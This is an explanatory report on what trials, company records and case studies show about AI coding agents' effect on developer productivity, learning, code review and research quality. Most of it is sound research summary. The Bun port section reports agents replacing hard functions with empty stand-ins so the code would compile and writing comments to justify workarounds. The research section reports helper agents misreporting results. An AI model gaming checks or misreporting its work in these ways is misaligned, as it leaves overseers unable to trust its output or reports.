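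In a randomized trial, a coin flip decides for each task whether the developer may use AI. The two groups of tasks are then about equally hard on average, so any difference in time beyond what chance would produce comes from the AI. Developers still record how long each task took, but they don't have to guess how long it would have taken without AI, which people seem to be bad at.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

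METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the procedure:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from an open-source project they regularly worked on, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours.
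2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip allowed or forbade AI for that task. When the flip allowed it, developers could use any AI tool, or none.
4. The developer did the work, submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

Developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so AI couldn't appear to help just because it led them to write longer code or split one task into three.

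The 16 developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. With AI allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The trial measured the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

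The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

In METR's trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Developers had forecast 76 minutes, and after the study they believed it had taken 80. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts METR surveyed were further off, predicting 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

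The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, even after weeks of using it.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that developers misjudged how the AI affected their speed. They were free to work without it, so anyone who realised it was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

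Two other factors concerned the projects. The code was large and complicated, and the developers already knew it well, so AI had less to add. The slowdown was greater on tasks in which they considered themselves expert. The AI tools also lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as which odd-looking line has to stay for compatibility with older versions.

The last was the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. In a sample of screen recordings, when AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

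Inexperience with the tools is a popular explanation for the slowdown and remains possible. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours of using it. METR cautions that all these subgroup comparisons rest on too few tasks to support firm conclusions.

One participant, the only active maintainer of a JavaScript project of about a million lines, did nine tasks with AI and ten without. Finding out why some tests ran slowly took just over four hours with AI, against a forecast of 30 minutes. When asked to write tests, the agent ignored the project's conventions despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, so the maintainer had to keep checking its output and rewriting the instructions. Getting an agent to do the repetitive work felt like a game and was more enjoyable than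 typing out dozens of similar tests. The maintainer didn't think it was faster. (Some of the ten tasks without AI also overran their forecasts, so no single task proves much.)

### Easy tasks and real projects

An earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite. Developers were asked to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster than those without it. METR objects that a basic web server probably resembles much of the model's training data, and that developers could see the tests their code had to pass. Few programmers spend most of their time writing small programs from scratch with the tests already supplied.

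The two results are compatible. METR notes that developers might save a lot of time on small new projects or in code they don't know. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomized, and found that average gains differed by setting. The average gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory gain was clearly different from zero.

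Maier and colleagues also found that the overall estimate didn't grow as they added newer studies, and suggest that better models may not be the main driver of productivity. This seems premature, because a running average over 16 results changes slowly. The studies also end in 2025, and GitHub Copilot is the most common tool in them, so they provide little evidence about the coding agents of 2026.

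### The follow-up, and the developers who wouldn't give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories, including some smaller and newer projects. METR (2026) published the raw results in February 2026 but warned that it considered them unreliable.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new recruits |
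|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | 19% more | 18% less | 4% less |
| Confidence interval | 2% more to 39% more | 38% less to 9% more | 15% less to 9% more |

METR reports the later results as a "speedup" of −18% and −4%. The negative numbers mean that tasks took less time, though a reader could easily take them for slowdowns. Both intervals include zero change. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes a different misreading, in which people present the 18% as a demonstrated productivity gain.

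The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The lower pay probably made people less willing too.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts the time to 90 minutes on five of them and to 40 minutes on the other five, saving 35% overall. If the developer submits only the first five to a randomized trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. More careful randomization wouldn't fix this, because the trial can only randomize the tasks that developers submit.

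METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This assumes developers are right about which tasks AI helps with most, but in the first trial they were badly wrong about its average effect. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to METR's view. It estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests developers' expectations were partly right. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying alternatives and gives no margin of error, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

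TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. This raised the estimate to 20%. As TFD says, this is a rough illustration, because nobody has data on the tasks that developers kept back.

Other problems affected the timing. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the slowest of them, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit.

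METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR also relied on conversations with participants, which is a concern because participants had been so wrong the first time. The results from the ten returning developers suggest an improvement, but those ten may not be typical of the original 16.

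METR listed several possible redesigns, each with a drawback. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but would be less realistic than having them work on their own projects. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent that choice, but would deter even more of those who rely on AI from taking part. Employers can run randomized trials more easily because they can assign tools to their staff. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 302 customer service workers an agent to supervise and left 345 without one, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). METR doesn't appear to have published results from a redesigned trial.

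### How much faster people feel

There is no reliable trial of 2026 tools, so much of the evidence about them comes from self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. By comparison, finishing a task in 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. The respondents weren't the developers in the trial and may have had better tools or more suitable work, but the gap is large.

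Their estimates were lower when METR asked about value instead of speed, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. If they would not have built it without AI, the gain in value may be small despite the large speedup.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or they may be overcorrecting. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

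### What developers learn when they delegate

Using AI might leave developers knowing less about a task even when it saves them no time. In a trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers learned Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features. One group had an AI assistant in a chat sidebar, and the other had none. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

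The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The largest difference was on debugging questions, which matters because finding faults is what a person supervising an AI most needs to do. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among people who used the assistant, scores varied widely with how they used it. The four who handed over all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. The seven who only asked it conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average of those who worked by hand. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the accompanying paper, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), identifies three ways of using AI that were associated with good quiz scores, so using an assistant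 doesn't have to mean learning less.

The Decoder pointed out that agents could make the effect worse because they need less involvement than a chat assistant. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where they had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. They randomly gave students either an agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets. Both used GPT-4.1, an old model by then.

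Students with the agent built more accurate pages in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what a piece of it was for. Those who approved the agent's changes file by file scored higher than those who accepted them automatically, but still below the chatbot group's average. Unlike METR's developers, who misjudged their speed, the students noticed that they understood less, but they still preferred the agent.

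Finally, every student had to add features to their own page using only the chatbot. The agent group did at most slightly better than the others, despite starting from better code. After adjusting for the quality of the first version, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent group did worse. This adjusted result is weaker evidence than the others because the agent affected the quality of the first version, so the comparison no longer rests purely on random assignment.

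Some of the lost knowledge, such as the name of every function, may not matter to someone who will always have an agent available. The loss matters more if they have to judge whether the agent's next change is safe.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who had AI with students who didn't, 55 in all. Those with AI scored 89% on the coding assessment, against 69% for those without, but remembered less of the content immediately afterwards. The gap in recall was the same 48 hours later, when 41% of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of their code.

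Two days is still a very short time for learning a profession. The evidence from whole courses is less clear. Maier and colleagues found no significant effect on exam results across ten studies of learning, but six of the ten weren't fully randomized, and results depended on whether students could use AI in the exam. Only observational records cover longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and found that those with a style of practice associated with AI improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for major contests. Programmers who were improving slowly anyway may have turned to AI more, so this can't establish that AI held them back.

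### From single tasks to teams

METR's trial counted the time a developer spent on a task, including changes after review, but not the reviewer's time. If AI saved the developer 20 minutes but the reviewer needed an extra 30 to understand the code, the trial would record a saving even though the team lost ten minutes. The trial also measured nothing after the task was finished. Code that nobody on the project fully understands might take longer to change a year later, and neither METR's trials nor an hour-long test with students would detect this.

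The percentage of time saved on particular tasks is also smaller when measured against a whole job. Suppose a developer spends 40% of the week on the kind of task METR timed, and the rest in meetings, reviewing and planning. An 18% saving on those tasks frees up about 7% of the week. But a trial that fixes the list of tasks in advance misses any gain from work people would not have attempted without AI. It is also hard to measure the time each task takes when a developer runs four agents at once.

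Measuring teams instead lets developers decide what counts as one task after they know whether they have AI, a problem that METR's design avoided. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites field experiments with this problem at three large companies, in which developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks and the less experienced gained most. Researchers don't agree on a better measure of productivity either. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different productivity measures across studies of AI coding assistants, and the typical study used only five.

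## What happened in companies and code repositories

Company records can cover whole teams for years, and they show what happens to a code change after a developer submits it, which METR's trials mostly left out. The drawback is that developers choose for themselves when to start using an agent and how heavily to use it.

A change to a program typically goes through these steps:

1. Someone describes a fault or a wanted feature, and the team agrees on what to do.
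2. A developer or an agent edits the code and saves the work as a series of commits, small labelled changes that a developer can undo.
3. The developer or agent opens a pull request, and automatic tests run.
4. Another developer reviews the pull request and approves it or asks for changes.
5. Someone merges it into the main code.
6. The team packages many merged changes into a release, a numbered version that people can install.
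7. People decide whether to use it.

Agents save the most time on the second step. They can also open pull requests and comment on pull requests from others, but people still make most of the decisions about what to build and when to release it.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within 12 months by adopting AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

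In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Among the 246 developers who were active throughout, output rose 2.3-fold, so the increase didn't come from hiring more productive people.

This before-and-after comparison gives AI the credit for everything else that changed at the company. To separate AI's effect, the researchers used a method called staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on developers having started to use AI in different months. Their preferred version has the form

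log(pull requests by developer i in month t) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × adoptedᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is the developer's usual level, δₜ is whatever affected everyone that month, and adoptedᵢₜ is 1 if the developer used Cursor or Claude Code that month and 0 if not. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues who haven't started go from 20 to 24. The first rise is 1.5-fold and the second 1.2-fold, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25%.

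The method assumes that without AI, the developer's output would have changed as their colleagues' did. Output was flat in the months before developers started using AI, which supports this assumption. But it doesn't rule out that someone keen to meet the target started using AI and changed their working habits in the same month.

The main estimate is that by April 2026, AI had raised a given developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as the developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. But the size of the gain is uncertain. The study's preferred method gave an average gain of 22% over the whole period after adoption. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted, gave 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero.

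He and his colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate a gain that grows over time. They may be right, but the growth is the least certain part of their estimate. Developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy AI use could partly result from high output.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer pull requests aren't necessarily more useful, though, and the researchers had no measure of what the added code accomplished. Developers also worked about one more day per month than before, which explains at most a fifth of the total gain.

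They regard their result as an upper bound for what other companies should expect, because conditions were unusually favourable. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Much of the code was also fairly new. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%, but in older ones the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers working on large, mature projects.

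### From writing code to reviewing it

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
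| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number without review grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

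Changes that did get a careful review took longer to finish. Pull requests with the company's AI label took about 20% longer to go from their first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, nine out of ten pull requests that received written comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time limit peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests came down again, but only because fewer pull requests went through careful review.

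It is harder to tell whether the code got worse. The merge rate, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. The fall didn't track individual developers' adoption of AI, so AI may not be the cause. Even a steady merge rate would be weak evidence that quality had held up, because reviewers had become less demanding.

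Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, but each developer's bug fixes grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Some of these fixes may have repaired faults that AI had introduced, while others may have cleared a backlog of old ones. In the week after merging a pull request with the AI label, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than especially busy with repairs.

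This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't rule out faults that take months to cause trouble, or a gradual loss of understanding among the people who maintain the code. The researchers advise companies to set targets for review depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

### From merged code to software that people use

A merged change still has to be released before people can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through these later steps. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal usage data and compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

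The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many of today's apparent non-users may be privately using another AI tool. Adopters might still have been about to start a big project, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers tested for this by applying the same method to the adoption of coding tools that don't use AI.

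The table shows the combined effect of adopting all the tools, relative to using none.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The main comparison is between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, but the two figures cover slightly different tools. According to Eastwood's MIT Sloan business school summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without them, the rise in commits is 140%, still far larger than the rise in releases.

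The shrinkage at each stage probably has a different cause. The steepest drop comes after lines of code, perhaps because agents write more lines than a person would for the same change. At the company with the doubling target, pull requests gained lines while the number of files in each stayed the same, which may also reflect wordier code. Little is lost between commits and pull requests.

The smaller increase in projects than in pull requests doesn't necessarily mean that work was lost, because a developer who makes twice as many improvements to one project still counts as working on one project. Similarly, a team that releases a new version every month can put twice as much work into each version without releasing more often. The 30% figure may therefore underestimate how much more work reaches users.

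Demirer and colleagues put most of the emphasis on human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human or AI effort at that stage. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the stage depends on the material it receives, and σ is how easily more of that material can make up for a lack of effort. The researchers estimate a low σ of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

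When θ is 0.5, using agents to double the amount of code increases output at the next stage by 21%, and producing ten times as much code increases it by 26%. Even unlimited code would increase it by only 26%, because the same people have the same hours to review the code and fit it together. The formula leaves out that developers can spend some of the time they save on writing code reviewing it instead. The researchers also chose σ to fit the shrinkage they had observed, so the model shows that human bottlenecks could explain the shrinkage but can't rule out the other explanations.

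The gains shrink further once software is published. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications had risen since mid-2025 across four marketplaces, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But the total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience.

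The extra applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. People also have limited time for new apps, however good they are. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where a tool for six colleagues could be valuable without ever appearing in a marketplace.

In Eastwood's summary, Demirer suggests that companies use smaller teams and move people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. This should help if people are the bottleneck, but it would do little for an app that nobody wants.

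### Why the share of AI-written code says little about productivity

Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google's figure, for example, was half, measured by counting characters from autocomplete. A programmer who accepts half of every line as a suggestion doesn't necessarily do twice as much work, because they may save a few seconds of typing on each line but still spend as long deciding what the next one should do.

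The two measures differed widely at the company with the doubling target. By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests carried the AI label, but output had only about doubled. The average developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from about 21 before the mandate, when few carried the label. About 40 of the 44 carried the label and four did not, so roughly 17 of the 40 replaced pull requests that developers would previously have written themselves, and only about 23 were additional.

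AI's share of code also depends on which easily counted unit is used. The share looks larger when measured in lines than in pull requests, because agents produce so many lines. Either share can approach 100% even if the code adds no new features.

### The Bun port

In May 2026, agents rewrote almost all of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in a programming language called Zig and wanted to move it to another, Rust, without changing its behaviour. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He is therefore describing his employer's model working on his employer's software.

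Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves. Bun's developers sometimes forgot to, or did it twice, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes before the code can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thought translating it to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and that they would never have done it.

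With agents it took 11 days and one supervising engineer:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For each file, two separate instances of Claude looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections.
3. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. As many as 64 instances of Claude worked through them at the same time.
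4. The agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the failures until the whole set passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.
5. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the result.

Sumner mostly supervised by correcting the agents' instructions instead of their code. At first the agents shared a folder and kept discarding each other's unfinished work, so he banned the commands that caused this. When he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Agents also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He says both habits stopped within a few hours.

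The merged change added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read them. Sumner compared a lot of the new code with the old by eye, but he relied mainly on about 60,000 tests, which contained over a million checks. The team had written the tests in TypeScript, which both versions of Bun can run, so the tests worked on the new version unchanged.

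The old program also defined what the new one should do. Most software work has no reference like this. A new feature has no earlier version to compare it with, and someone has to write its tests. This is probably why agents could rewrite a large, five-year-old program in 11 days when AI did so little for the older repositories at the company with the doubling target. The port is therefore a poor guide to how quickly agents could build a program like Bun from scratch.

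By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced and the tests had missed. The team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent had placed an essential operation inside a check that Rust removes from the version users run, so the code worked only in the version developers use for testing. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded.

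Nineteen is a small number for a change of this size, but the count comes from the person responsible for the port and predates the general release, so it is probably incomplete. But some users already had the new version by then. Sumner says Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found a version number in his own copy that supports this.

The port also brought benefits. Sumner lists 128 bugs that affect the last Zig version but not the Rust one. In a test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Some of the improvement came from work the team did after the port.

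At Anthropic's public prices, the work before the merge would have cost about $165,000. That is probably much less than three engineers' pay for a year, but it leaves out Sumner's time, the later repairs and the years people spent writing the tests.

### Open-source maintainers

Sumner wanted the change, knew the code and could give the agents new instructions when they went wrong. Open-source maintainers often have none of these advantages, because anyone can send them a pull request. A small group of experienced contributors usually reviews everything, often without pay, and they can't add staff as a company can.

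Coding agents spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces that these agents leave, such as a credit as co-author of a commit. It estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% of the projects had adopted agents within months of the tools becoming common. These figures don't show how much of the code agents wrote or how good that code was.

The research on quality is mixed. Studies reviewed by He and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests merge faster than others but are accepted less often, and that agents' code needs more rewriting later. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up in the short term but ended up with more complex code. However, a controlled experiment found that developers had no more difficulty modifying code that someone else had written with AI than code written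 without it.

Even if the average contribution were only slightly worse, maintainers could end up merging less good work. Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week and each review takes half an hour, so they can review ten pull requests. At first ten arrive each week, and five are worth merging. Then agents make contributions easier to write, and 30 arrive, of which nine are worth merging. The project now receives more good work, but if the maintainer can't tell which pull requests are good without reviewing them, ten reviews will find only about three worth merging.

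A contributor can use an agent to produce work in minutes, while the maintainer does nearly all of the checking. One study that He and colleagues cite found this pattern in open-source projects, where AI's extra output left more maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. At a company, the author and the reviewer at least work for the same employer, which has a reason to care about both people's time.

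Bug reports raise the same problem, and Bun's testing suggests a way to reduce it. Since the port, a program has been feeding unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. When an input causes a fault, Claude writes a pull request that reproduces and fixes it, and a person reviews the pull request. According to Sumner, 100 billion runs led to only about 15 pull requests. Each starts from an input that makes Bun fail, so a reviewer can quickly confirm that the bug is real. A report that an agent writes just from reading the code may describe a fault that doesn't exist, and a maintainer may need hours to rule it out. If a project requires a working demonstration with every report, the sender has to show that the fault is real before a maintainer reviews it.

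## Agents in scientific and AI research

Errors in research are rarely as obvious as a program crashing. To check a result, a person may have to read the earlier literature, inspect the data and rerun an experiment, which can take nearly as much skill as doing the research.

A research project involves searching for what others have found, building software, running experiments, choosing which questions and ideas to pursue, and judging whether the results hold up. In AI research, agents now do the searching and software building fairly well. They are much worse at choosing what to pursue and judging results, which weakens their experiments.

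Most tests miss this because they give the agent a number to improve, such as the time a small model takes to train. A few developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider this weak evidence. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

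### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tried a third method. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other asked for a detector that warns when the data reaching a model for tables have changed in kind. The procedure was the same for both:

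1. The original authors wrote out the question without hinting at promising approaches.
2. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw scaffold, got six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, time on graphics processors and full access to the web.
3. The agent could send drafts to a second agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools.
4. The original authors graded the final paper as they would a conference submission.

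| Criterion | Personas paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Twelve collaborators had made predictions before they saw any results, and their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

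**Searching** went fairly well. The literature reviews impressed both authors, although the finished papers cited far fewer works than the originals (36 against 69, and 16 against 52) and discussed them only shallowly. AI search was also useful in mathematics. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of a solution. The announcement was embarrassing, but GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that a specialist had missed.

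**Engineering** went better than expected. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system folder was missing. The only problem they couldn't fix was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Agents have also become good at rerunning other people's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time in 2024, and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later.

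The agents were much worse at deciding which experiments to run. They tested their ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when those tests found nothing. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent on the detector question rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

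Quick tests can miss ideas that work. Suppose two of six ideas would succeed, but a small experiment detects a working idea only 30% of the time. An agent that tries each idea once has a 49% chance (0.7²) of rejecting both working ideas and concluding that nothing works. These agents also started with their most ambitious ideas, so they rejected those first, based on weak tests.

The agents had trouble choosing what to try mainly after the first setback. Both authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But neither agent ever started again, though each could have handed the question to a fresh copy of itself. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The set-up may have encouraged this, because an agent had to submit a paper and couldn't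 report that it had found no answer.

**Judging** the results failed in a less obvious way. The second agent rejected every draft over about 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the human experts' objections. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside dozens of minor ones, and the first agent responded to all of them by adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. It isn't clear that the AI reviewers could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Running them on the two human-written papers would be a simple test.

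Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found no attempt to hide or invent data. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. A supervisor could therefore have trusted the numbers in these papers more than the conclusions.

### How far two papers can be trusted

The obvious weakness is the small number of papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question their own way, which could have made them judge a different approach harshly. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team disclosed this and released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public.

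The study also has no human comparison on the same schedule. The original authors worked for months, and a good researcher with only six days might not have produced a publishable paper either. But the agents didn't run out of time or money. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected it again.

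To see whether a better model or scaffold would help, the team repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the earlier work by finding a real dataset, but it still ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. The team couldn't fairly test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

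### When research has a score

Agents do much better on research questions where a program can score each attempt. Wen and colleagues (2026), whose work Kirgis and colleagues summarise, had a team of agents look for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. AI safety researchers study this setup as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Each idea's score was the strong model's performance after training, and the agents did better than a limited human baseline. In another project, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline.

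In both cases the agent could be wrong most of the time and still make progress, because it kept a change only if the score went up. An agent studying personas has no such score, because part of its job is deciding what would count as an answer.

How much agents' failures on open-ended questions slow AI progress depends on how much of AI research can be scored. AI companies might make rapid progress mainly by improving well-defined metrics, in which case these failures would slow them down less. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in a report on the economics of AI that improves itself, distinguish broad gains in research ability from gains in only some narrow skills, and call for more data on which is happening. Kirgis and colleagues also don't claim to know which it is.

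### What the laboratories measure

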